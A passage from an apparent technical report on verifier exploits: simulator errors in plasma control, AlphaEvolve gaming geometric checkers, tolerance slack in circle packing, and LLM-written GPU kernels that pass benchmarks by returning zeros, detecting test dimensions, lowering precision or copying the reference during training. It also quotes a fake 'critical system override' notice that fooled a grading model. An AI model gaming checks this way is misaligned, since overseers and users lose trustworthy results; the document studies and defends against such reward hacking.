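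The updated training also loosened the tolerance of the simulator's equation solver from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which made training two to three times as fast. In principle, this gives a policy more numerical error to exploit. Tracey and colleagues saw no significant effect on control in simulation, and the updated policy outperformed the earlier one on the real machine too, so there is no sign that the looser tolerance did serious harm.

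The same team anticipated another exploit. To speed up training, they split a long task into shorter pieces, each starting from a computed plasma state. A policy could then drive the coil currents dangerously high near the end of a piece, because the next piece would begin with fresh values. Some of the simulators still ran the full task, which has no such resets, and the team saw no sign of the exploit in simulation or on TCV.

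Later work on other plasma controllers has found similar gaps. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a policy followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the tokamak, where steady errors persisted. The learned simulator had no actuator delays, so the effects of each action were unrealistically clear. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) warns that a learned plasma model can forecast well and still be unsuitable for training a controller, because the trained policy changes which states the model has to predict. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) trained a policy on a reconstruction of one discharge and evaluated it on another to check whether it depended on one set of conditions, then reported tests on the device.

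### Randomizing the simulator's parameters

A simulator with fixed parameters lets a policy specialize in one version of the physics. Parameter randomization, also called domain randomization, changes the parameters between episodes. Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile at the start of each episode, within ranges taken from real experiments. They also varied the power supplies' voltage offsets and added noise to the sensors.

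Suppose a trick earns 10 points at one of 20 equally likely settings and loses 1 point at each of the others. Training only at the favorable setting reinforces the trick, but training across all 20 discourages it because its average reward is then −0.45.

This works only if the policy can't tell which setting it is in. Otherwise, it could use the trick only where it succeeds. Degrave and colleagues didn't give the policy the sampled values, but a policy with memory might still infer them from how the plasma responds. This may be one reason to be careful with such policies, which the researchers warned could specialize too closely in the simulator's dynamics. To correct persistent errors in the plasma current, Tracey and colleagues therefore gave a policy without memory the running average of the error as an extra input.

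*Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) recommends adding noise to a simulator's models of contact and light so that a robot's behavior can't exploit their inaccuracies. The paper cites 1995 work by Jakobi and colleagues, so the idea is older than modern reinforcement learning.

Randomization cannot remove an error that all the settings share. In the spring example, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1 + (wh)² at each step, which is greater than 1 for every frequency and every time step. If wh varies between 0.05 and 0.15, the energy grows by a factor of 12 to 4.6 billion over 1,000 steps. A policy that exploits the growth earns false reward in every episode. Switching to semi-implicit Euler removes the growth.

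Effects missing from every version of the simulator cause a similar problem. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking policies in one physics engine and tested them in another. In one comparison, adding joint stiffness that was absent from training reduced walking speed to 0.06 meters per second, a tracking error of 91.9 percent. The paper's method instead disturbs joint torques during training, which can imitate effects that no adjustable parameter represents.

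## AlphaEvolve's geometry problems and the circle-packing records

Pure geometry has no model-form error because its equations don't represent a physical system. But a program that checks a geometric construction can still be wrong, because it works with a limited number of digits, tests a limited number of points or moments, and often allows a tolerance. Mathematicians who used the search system AlphaEvolve in 2025 had to deal with all three weaknesses.

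### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a tool for improving computer code and for work on mathematical problems. By the following spring, Google DeepMind (2026) was also reporting quantum circuits that AlphaEvolve had suggested for simulating molecules. The user supplies a short starting program and an evaluator, which is a verifier that runs a program and gives its output a numerical score. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

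1. It selects some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. A language model rewrites them into new programs.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the high scorers become material for the next round.

The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so an exploit found by AlphaEvolve is evidence about search, not about training.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For most constructions, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object instead of programs that write one down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. The language model may write code that exploits a weakness in the evaluator, or an ordinary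 numerical optimizer inside the program may find one by chance.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the problems, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, writes in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (5 November 2025) that AlphaEvolve is "extremely good" at finding exploits in verifiers, and that designing a verifier without them took considerable human effort.

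### Points that almost coincide

One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computed distances contain round-off error, so the first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between their distances were too small for the verifier to detect.

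For example, a polygon can have four corners within 10⁻¹² of one another and four more in a similar cluster one unit away. The distances from any corner to the four in the opposite cluster then differ by at most 10⁻¹², so a verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ accepts the polygon. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help, because the clusters can shrink with it. A relative tolerance doesn't help either, because the distances being compared are all close to 1.

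Even a tolerance of zero fails if the program uses ordinary floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. The computer can store (0, 0) and (10⁻²⁰, 0) as two different points. Their distances from (1, 0) are 1 and 1 − 10⁻²⁰, and both round to exactly 1.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic instead. In exact arithmetic, if all coordinates are fractions of whole numbers, the squared distances are fractions too, and the program can compare them without rounding. But a verifier that accepts only fractions would exclude some valid shapes, such as equilateral triangles in the plane, whose coordinates can't all be fractions. To include them, the verifier must also handle numbers like √3 symbolically.

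Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounds outward, so the true value stays between them. Take two circles of radius 0.7 with centers at (0, 0) and (1, 1):

distance between centers = √2, which lies in [1.414, 1.415]

gap = distance − 0.7 − 0.7, which lies in [0.014, 0.015]

The whole interval is above zero, so the circles cannot overlap. With radii of 0.7071, the gap lies in [−0.0002, 0.0008], which includes zero, so the calculation is inconclusive. A conservative verifier then rejects the circles or repeats the calculation with more digits. Two more digits put the gap between 0.00001 and 0.00002, so the circles do not overlap.

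With enough digits, this method can prove that two distances differ, which exposes the clusters, but it can't prove that two distances are equal. The intervals of equal distances overlap at any number of digits, and intervals also overlap when the difference is too small for the digits used. Confirming a true solution to the polygon problem therefore requires another method, such as exact algebra or a proof that an exact solution exists near the computed one.

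### A sofa that passes through the wall

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve chose a list of times and described the sofa's path by its position at each one. If a verifier checks only those times, the sofa can cut through a wall between them. In the extreme case, the list has only two times, one with the sofa in the first corridor and one with it in the second, and a sofa of any length passes the check.

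Tao and his colleagues designed a score that counts only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. The post describes the score as a way to prevent clipping but doesn't mention a sofa that clipped, so it is weaker evidence of an observed exploit than the polygon case.

A simpler problem shows how such a score changes what the search gains from coarse sampling. A straight wall swings once around a fixed point, always at a distance of 1. The largest shape it never cuts is a disc of radius 1, with an area of π, about 3.1416. A naive verifier checks the wall only at regularly spaced angles and counts every point that is inside the wall at all of them. These points form a polygon whose corners extend beyond the disc.

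A conservative verifier adds a safety margin. If the wall turns by *a* radians between checks, it is always within *a*/2 radians of its position at the nearest check, so its distance from any point of the disc differs from the distance at that check by at most *a*/2. The verifier therefore counts only points that are at least *a*/2 inside the wall at every check, because these are also safe between checks.

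| Wall checked every | Naive area | Conservative area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 3.1496 | 2.6239 |
| 1 degree | 3.1417 | 3.0871 |
| 0.1 degrees | 3.1416 | 3.1361 |

The naive score is always too high, and it is highest for the coarsest sampling, so a search that can choose its own sampling will choose a coarse one. The conservative score is always too low, because discretization error can only lower it. It rises as the sampling gets finer, so the search scores higher by describing the motion more accurately.

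With the conservative score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the Gerver sofa, the best possible shape for the original problem, and found new designs for variants, including a three-dimensional one. Conservative scoring also worked for problems with integrals, which a computer approximates by a sum over a grid. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve could choose its own grid without trouble, as long as the score accounted for the largest error the grid could cause.

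A conservative score can still rank two submissions in the wrong order, because a good shape sampled coarsely may score below a worse one sampled finely. This may slow the search, but it cannot produce a false record.

### Conditions checked only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. One cause they give is a verifier that checks only separate points when a condition, such as being positive, must hold for the whole function. For example, a verifier might test a function at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all these points, but it is negative over half of each period and averages zero.

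With a bound on the function's slope, a verifier can rule out negative values between the points it checks. If the slope never exceeds *L* and the points are a distance *h* apart, the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 between a point and the midpoint to the next one. Requiring a value of at least *Lh*/2 at every point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. The cosine has a slope of up to 628, so it would need a value of at least 3.14 at each point, and it fails.

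Another solution is to restrict the search to functions for which a finite check is complete. One of the 67 problems concerns the autoconvolution of a non-negative function *f* on an interval of length ½:

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx

The aim is to minimize the ratio of this function's highest value to the square of the area under *f*. AlphaEvolve used step functions, which are constant on each of *n* equal pieces of the interval. Such a function is non-negative everywhere if its *n* heights are. Its autoconvolution is piecewise linear, so the highest value occurs where two segments meet, and checking those finitely many points gives the exact maximum apart from round-off. With 600 pieces, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known ratio from 1.5098 to 1.5032.

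A related problem allows negative heights and asks for the largest absolute value of the autoconvolution, but the published evaluator computed the wrong quantity. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code found the largest value first and then took its absolute value. If the autoconvolution ranges from −5 to 3, the correct answer is 5, but the code returns 3. Since a lower score is better, the code did not penalize large negative values.

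The step function behind AlphaEvolve's reported 1.4557 scores substantially worse under the correct formula. So does the construction behind the previous record of 1.4581. Since that construction didn't come from AlphaEvolve, the error doesn't show that AlphaEvolve found a loophole of its own. Interval arithmetic would not have caught the error, because it would only have computed the wrong quantity more precisely.

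Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from inexpensive language models as another source of loopholes. In one puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to write a question for such a model. A comment under Tao's post quotes a question that got a perfect score. The question included a false notice of a "critical system override" and an instruction for the model to answer truthfully.

### A clock among the inputs

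In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), the evolved program exploited information that the verifier passed to it. Mathematicians try to remove singular points, where a geometric shape crosses itself or has a sharp tip, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that this process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives the current shape a rank that keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

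Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to evolve ranking functions and scored them on a simplified version of the process. In the first few runs, some functions used signals such as the number of components that the blow-ups had created so far. That number grows as the process continues, so a rank that falls as the number rises will keep falling whether or not the shape is getting simpler.

Bérczi then limited the input to a fixed list of features of the current state and had the verifier run each function twice on the same input to check that the outputs matched. Running each function twice catches those with hidden memory or random behavior, but not those that read a clock from their input. Removing the exploit therefore depends on the list of features. The final list still contains a count of such components at the current stage, so some of the signal may remain.

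The test examples also mattered. An evolved function made no errors on 71 examples, but Bérczi later found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. A new function then passed an extended set of 100 examples, which is also evidence rather than proof.

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a computer-checked proof for one of their results. AlphaEvolve found a construction of Kakeya sets, finite sets of points that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system derived a proof, and a third translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

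### Packing 26 circles

A tolerance does much less harm in another of AlphaEvolve's problems, placing 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size but must not overlap or stick out of the square. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635863, using an evaluator with no tolerance. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, allows circles to overlap or stick out by up to 10⁻⁶.

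The simplest exploit is to add 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ to every radius of a valid packing. Each touching pair then overlaps by the permitted 10⁻⁶, and the sum of the radii grows by 26 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

A search can't gain much more than this, because the slack can raise the best achievable score by at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Any packing that passes with the slack can be made valid in two steps. Subtracting 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ from every radius removes all overlaps and lowers the score by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Some circles may still stick out by 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, but scaling the whole arrangement down by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁶ makes it fit and lowers the score by another 0.26 × 10⁻⁵.

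*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used OpenEvolve's checker for the same kind of search and reached 2.635983. This beats AlphaEvolve's result by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times what the slack could contribute, so most of the improvement must be real.

Lange and colleagues found that subtracting 10⁻⁸ from every radius made the packing pass AlphaEvolve's exact check and reduced the sum of the radii only from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284. In a separate run that used the exact check from the start, the search needed more samples and reached 2.635978, slightly less than the main run but still above AlphaEvolve's score.

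Slack in the check can help during a search because many circles touch in the best packings. A numerical optimizer places these circles with errors far smaller than 10⁻⁶, but an exact check rejects a nearly perfect packing if there is any overlap. Lange and colleagues therefore recommend searching with a relaxed check and correcting the result afterward.

Lange and colleagues report a slack of 10⁻⁶ for ShinkaEvolve's main run, while Wang and colleagues say that ShinkaEvolve used 10⁻⁷. Lange and colleagues are the better source because they were describing their own run, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the result. Removing 10⁻⁸ from each radius was enough to eliminate any overlap, so no two circles in the original packing overlapped by more than 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is well within both figures.

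In the packing problem, a small tolerance allows only a small exploit, because the false gain is at most proportional to the slack. In the polygon problem, however, any tolerance above zero lets a worthless answer get a perfect score. Judging how dangerous a tolerance is therefore requires knowing what a search can do with it, as well as its size. The same applies to the tolerances in checks of GPU code.

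### Training a model with the slack in place

ThetaEvolve adds reinforcement learning to this kind of search. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to update the weights of an eight-billion-parameter language model while it worked on a problem. In each step, the model wrote 512 programs. A program received a reward of −0.1 if its packing failed the validity check. If the packing was valid, the reward was the sum of its circles' radii. Each program had to save its packing to a separate file, and the evaluator was in a file the model couldn't change, so that a program couldn't rewrite its own test.

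The check allowed the same 10⁻⁶ tolerance as OpenEvolve's. Wang and colleagues then shrank the radii slightly to get a result for the strict problem.

| Packing | Slack | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | none | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, exact check throughout | none | 2.63597771 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run after shrinking | none | 2.63598284 |
| ThetaEvolve, after shrinking | none | 2.63598308 |
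| ShinkaEvolve, main run as scored | 10⁻⁶ | 2.63598310 |
| ThetaEvolve, best run as scored | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 |

ThetaEvolve's best score with slack is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ above its strict result. An excess of this size would arise if each of the 26 radii were 10⁻⁷ too large, a fifth of what the simple exploit allows. The best run may therefore have gained a little from the slack. The other two runs with training scored 2.6359831 and 2.6359833, much closer to the strict result, so there is no sign that training reliably taught the model to use the slack. The tolerances of the numerical optimizer inside the evolved program could also have produced the excess.

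ThetaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is safe. Wang and colleagues point out that their packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's if every radius were smaller by the full 10⁻⁶. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve is only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. ShinkaEvolve's uniform shrinking lowered its score by 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the order of the two could depend on how carefully each team removed the last overlaps. Wang and colleagues also note that the two packings look alike.

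Training made the search more effective. After 65 steps, three runs with training averaged 2.6359840, and three without it averaged 2.6354195. A smaller model trained on circle packing also made faster progress than its untrained version on problems it hadn't seen. If useful search habits can carry over this way, a habit of using slack might too, and it would do far more damage on a problem like the polygon than in circle packing. This is an inference, since the circle-packing runs show at most a trace of such a habit.

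### Records under a zero-tolerance check

In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) removed all tolerance for constraint violations. The system prompts a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, for a complete new solver in each round. A separate checker tests whether the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap, and recalculates the sum of the radii. It also shrinks the packing slightly to eliminate rounding effects.

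The checker shares no code with the solver, so a mistake in the solver's distance formula can't carry over to the check, and rewriting the solver leaves the check unchanged. The shrinking is still necessary because a rounding error in the last digit can make a comparison with zero tolerance wrong. A checker could also avoid this error by using exact arithmetic, which can decide every case because the stored coordinates and radii are fractions and the overlap test uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

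Sander's system tried 12 circle counts and beat the records for ten of them, all between 101 and 114 circles, by 2.4 to 5.4 percent. Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998, accepted the results. Numerical tolerances can't explain gains this large. For 101 circles, the sum of the radii rose by 0.125, over 2,000 times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could have added.

The new records are weaker evidence of the language model's contribution than the paper's title suggests. The simple solver that Sander started with beat all ten old records before the model changed anything. Judging by the scores, this solver accounted for at least three quarters of the gain over the old records, so those records were probably weak. For 26 and 32 circles, the system matched the existing records or came within 10⁻⁶ of them, but didn't beat either.

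## GPU kernels that pass numerical checks without computing the answer

Some checks of GPU code have a tolerance larger than the correct answer, so a program can pass without computing anything. In circle packing, by contrast, a tolerance of one millionth gave almost no advantage.

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the many parallel cores of a graphics processor. AI models spend most of their running time in kernels, so faster kernels save time and electricity, and developers increasingly use language models to write them. The verifier runs the submitted kernel and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It doesn't simulate a physical system, but it has to allow for round-off error, as verifiers that use simulators do. Researchers have also rechecked thousands of these kernels by other means,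 which makes GPU code the best-measured case of language models exploiting a verifier's error tolerance.

### The comparison formula

KernelBench (Ouyang et al., 2025) has become the standard test of how well language models write GPU kernels. Each of its 250 problems contains a calculation written in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, and the model writes a kernel to replace it. The benchmark measures how much faster the kernel runs than the original, but counts the speedup only if their outputs match.

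Requiring an exact match would reject good kernels, because computers round after every addition and the order of additions therefore matters. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0, since 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. The same numbers in the order 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 give 1. A parallel kernel adds numbers in a different order than the reference does, so KernelBench accepts an output if every number in it satisfies

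|kernel − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |kernel|

Some versions multiply by the reference value instead, which makes little difference at the usual settings. Both tolerances are 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16, two 16-bit formats with two to three significant digits. The 16-bit rule allows a deviation of about 0.51, or 1 percent, when the correct value is 50, but about 0.01, or ten times the correct value, when it is 0.001.

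### A softmax made of zeros

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In KernelBench's softmax problem, each row has 393,216 entries, so a correct entry averages about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) point out in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that the 16-bit tolerance is four thousand times that average, so an output of all zeros passes. Zeros also pass on three more of the 60 problems they examined. On two of the four, including softmax, zeros pass even at the FP32 tolerance.

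Two kernels in the researchers' own experiments passed numerical checks without computing the answer. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so each chunk added up to 1 and each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.741 times the baseline speed, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and scored 283 times the baseline speed.

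Both kernels came from ordinary sampling of a language model, without training on the score. Ranking kernels by speed was enough to bring them to the top. Training with KernelBench's score as the reward could make such kernels more common, but these experiments didn't test that.

The table compares three wrong outputs that pass the 16-bit check, assuming inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column gives the relative error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squares of the correct values.

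| Output | Sum of each row | Largest deviation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros everywhere | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28% |
| Softmax on chunks of 1,024 | 384 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 38,300% |

Setting the absolute tolerance to zero would reject all three, but also some correct kernels. Suppose a kernel subtracts two numbers near 1 and the true result is 10⁻⁶. FP32 stores each number with an error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the result can be off by 12 percent even if the kernel is flawless. A relative tolerance of 1 percent on every entry would reject that kernel.

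Agarwal and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the output as a whole, requiring a relative error below 2 percent and a largest deviation below 5 percent of the largest correct entry. A kernel that left one of the 4,096 softmax rows blank would pass the first condition, with a relative error of only 1/64, or 1.6 percent. It would fail the second, because its largest deviation would be about as large as the largest correct entry.

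They also test properties that the correct answer must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. This test catches the zeros and the chunks, but the table's second output passes because its rows also add up to 1. A row-sum test is therefore useful alongside a comparison with the reference but can't replace it.

Benchmark designers can also choose inputs that keep correct outputs well above the tolerance. When the researchers built their own benchmark, the largest correct output in one draft problem was only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they rescaled the inputs, that ratio was at least 38.9 on every problem.

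### Speeds that the hardware rules out

Agarwal and colleagues investigated the second kernel because its 283-fold speedup was physically impossible. A softmax kernel must read every input and write every output. For 1.6 billion 16-bit numbers, that means moving 6.4 gigabytes, which takes about 4 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second they consider achievable on their hardware.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker Nvidia, calculate such a limit for every problem:

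minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak computing speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

They flag any kernel that beats the limit for inspection. A flagged kernel isn't necessarily an exploit, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the arrays, and a kernel can legitimately save work when the data have a special structure. Modest false gains can also stay under the limit. For example, the chunked softmax read and wrote about as much data as a real one, and its speedup of 1.741 was plausible.

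### Test inputs that were all positive

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench tested ReLU kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel by the language model GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup.

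The kernel checked whether the input had the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216. For any other size, it ran a genuine ReLU. The prompt had included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had access to the dimensions and the range of values. A stricter tolerance couldn't have caught the shortcut, because its output was exactly right on every test. Tests at other sizes would have run the genuine ReLU.

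Zhang and colleagues therefore change only the input values. They run each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. With the signs reversed, the ReLU shortcut is off by as much as 1. They keep the dimensions the same because good kernels often depend on them. For example, a loop with a fixed length of 64 lets the compiler produce faster code.

On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven language models tested wrote a kernel that passed the original test and failed one of the new ones. Some of these failures were numerical mistakes rather than exploits. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which can lose most of its accuracy when the two are nearly equal. The kernel was accurate on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 on the larger ones.

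A few wrong kernels passed all four tests. In one problem, the input is a 32,768 by 32,768 table of predictions, with a label of +1 or −1 for each column. The kernel must compute the average error over all entries. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 assigned the labels to rows instead of columns. With random predictions, the two averages typically differ by about 10⁻⁵, far below the tolerance of 10⁻³. Testing with predictions that vary systematically from column to column would reveal the mistake.

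A kernel that returns only zeros can also be correct. One KernelBench problem replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative ones, so its answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly and scored a speedup of 235x. Zhang and colleagues removed this problem and two similar ones because the fault was in the task. Lin and colleagues' verifier rejects all-zero outputs only when the reference output isn't trivial. This rule would reject a softmax kernel that returns only zeros, but not the two kernels Agarwal and colleagues found, because their outputs weren't all zeros.

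### Lower precision than the task asked for

Lin and colleagues measured how often language model agents, which write, test and revise code over many steps, use exploits when trying to speed up kernels. On 235 problems drawn from current AI models, the researchers rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent). The most common exploit, found in 6.4 percent of all submissions, was computing with less precision than the task required. Most of the other rejected submissions manipulated the timing. Automatic checks and a language model reading the code identified the exploits, so the count leaves out any they missed and may include some false alarms.

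A typical precision exploit converts FP32 inputs to FP16, does the faster FP16 computation, and converts the result back to FP32. The output has the required format but is less precise. For example, FP16 stores 1/3 as 0.33325, an error of 8 × 10⁻⁵. KernelBench's FP32 rule allows an error of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a number of this size, so the value passes.

Lower precision can also be a legitimate optimization. Since 2020, Nvidia chips have offered a mode called TF32, which shortens FP32 numbers to 19 bits for matrix multiplication and can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing a kernel that uses TF32 with a baseline that doesn't, because they consider the loss of accuracy negligible when running neural networks and a PyTorch user can switch the mode on with a single line of code. With TF32 in the baseline and the additional input tests, GPT-5.5's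 average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Lin and colleagues permit lower internal precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. For FP32 and BF16 problems, they set that tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding 25 percent to the absolute tolerance those runs require. A good reward rule would state the permitted precision in advance, let the baseline use it too, and set the tolerance by the accuracy the task needs.

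The precision of intermediate results matters too. If a kernel adds 10,000 ones and stores the running total in FP16, the total stops at 2,048 because FP16 can't represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. FP16 can represent 10,000 exactly, so the kernel could use 16-bit inputs and outputs and still get the right answer if it kept the running total in FP32. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) tested for this problem in kernels that another system had already accepted. Of the kernels to which the test applied, 13.8 percent lacked a full-precision total.

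### What Kevin's trainers had to check

Kevin, a model from 2025, is an early example of reinforcement learning on KernelBench. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained the weights of a 32-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on 180 of the benchmark's problems. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

0.3 + (PyTorch's running time ÷ the kernel's running time)

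In the final version of training, the model could revise each kernel over four turns, and the reward for a turn included a discounted share of later scores. A slow first draft could therefore be rewarded for leading to a faster kernel.

The formula also rewards copying. A submission that calls the original PyTorch code is correct and runs at PyTorch's speed, so it scores 1.3, whereas a genuine kernel at half that speed scores 0.8. Before training, the model produced a correct kernel in only 11 percent of attempts, even with eight turns per attempt, so copying scored much better than trying to write one.

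Baronio and colleagues report that models copied the reference, and they added strict rules to stop it. Before the numerical comparison, a program checked that each submission was genuine code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for writing kernels, and looked for known forms of reward hacking. No numerical tolerance could have caught the copying, because a copied reference gives the right numbers.

A smaller model with seven billion parameters hacked the reward and failed to learn the task. The researchers attribute this to its weak starting ability, since a model that almost never writes a correct kernel gets almost no reward from honest attempts. When they gave partial credit for code that compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

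With the stricter rules, the model solved 82 percent of 100 test problems, up from 56 percent, and its kernels' average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. These figures predate the 2026 audits of KernelBench's checks, so they describe early training rather than what current models can do.

### The dispute over tolerances

*MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows that tightening a loose tolerance may not be enough, because a fixed threshold may have no good setting. In BF16, a correct multiplication of two 512 by 512 matrices can be off by 0.5, while a correct softmax is off by at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. The error also depends on the inputs. For a larger matrix multiplication, it ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2,000 as the size and spread of the input numbers changed.

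They then tested two components of language models, an attention block and a feed-forward block, each of which chains several calculations. They planted five bugs in the first and six in the second, and ran every version 20 times in BF16.

| Block | Fixed tolerance | Correct outputs rejected | Bugs missed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10⁻³ | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Attention | 10⁻² | 0 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
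| Feed-forward | 10⁻² | 20 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Feed-forward | 10⁻¹ | 0 of 20 | 2 of 6 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻², the check works acceptably for one block but rejects every correct output of the other. Yoo and colleagues propose checking each step separately, with a tolerance equal to the largest error in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. This method caught 72 of 100 buggy runs for attention, up from 60, and 100 of 120 for the feed-forward block, up from 65, without rejecting any correct output.

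The improvement was almost entirely in BF16, because in FP32 the fixed tolerance already caught nearly everything the separate checks caught. Both methods always caught a matrix multiplication that kept its running total in BF16 when the rest of the block used FP32, but neither ever caught it when the whole block used BF16. The researchers chose the bugs themselves, so the detection rates may differ for mistakes that language models make.

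Zhang and colleagues defend an FP32 tolerance of 10⁻³, looser than KernelBench's 10⁻⁴. The rounding error of a sum typically grows with the square root of the number of terms, so a million terms with errors around 10⁻⁷ give a total error around 10⁻⁴, and a chain of such steps can exceed the stricter tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ cut GPT-5.5's share of correct solutions on the simplest problems from 99 to 83 percent. It also raised the model's average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter check mainly excluded problems with large sums, where its kernels were slow.

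The choice also determines whether TF32 counts as correct. Yoo and colleagues switched it off for both the kernels and the baseline because it affected results at 10⁻⁴, while Zhang and colleagues made it part of the baseline and used 10⁻³.

### What accepted deviations do to whole models

A deviation in one kernel matters if it changes what the finished system does. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,160 published kernels that pass at KernelBench's tolerances by inserting them into 13 AI models for text, images and speech. In each of 2,739 tests, one new kernel replaced the original version of a calculation throughout a model.

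At least one final answer changed in 55.28 percent of the tests, but in the median test only 0.07 percent of answers changed. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of its original value in 94.7 percent of tests. In classification and multiple-choice tests where at most 1 percent of answers changed, 95.5 percent of the changes were on inputs where the model's top two options were less than five percentage points apart.

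Accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points in eleven tests. In the worst, the language model Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0 to 5.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Two kernels for Gemma's last layer each cut its accuracy by 59.5 points in FP16, and 840 of 1,000 questions then had at least one option whose score was infinite or undefined. Small deviations therefore don't explain all of the drops. A third kernel for the same layer changed no answers. The accepted kernels had evidently passed on test inputs that didn't trigger the failure, so a tighter tolerance on the same inputs might not have helped.

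Wang and colleagues also added random noise to correct kernels. In the larger model, Gemma-4-12B, adding noise of up to 0.01 to each number changed 73.6 percent of answers when it followed one normalization step, but none when it was applied to the last layer. A single tolerance is therefore far too loose for one step and stricter than necessary for another. They didn't repeat the experiments with other thresholds and don't claim to have found a safe one.

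### Properties that need no tolerance

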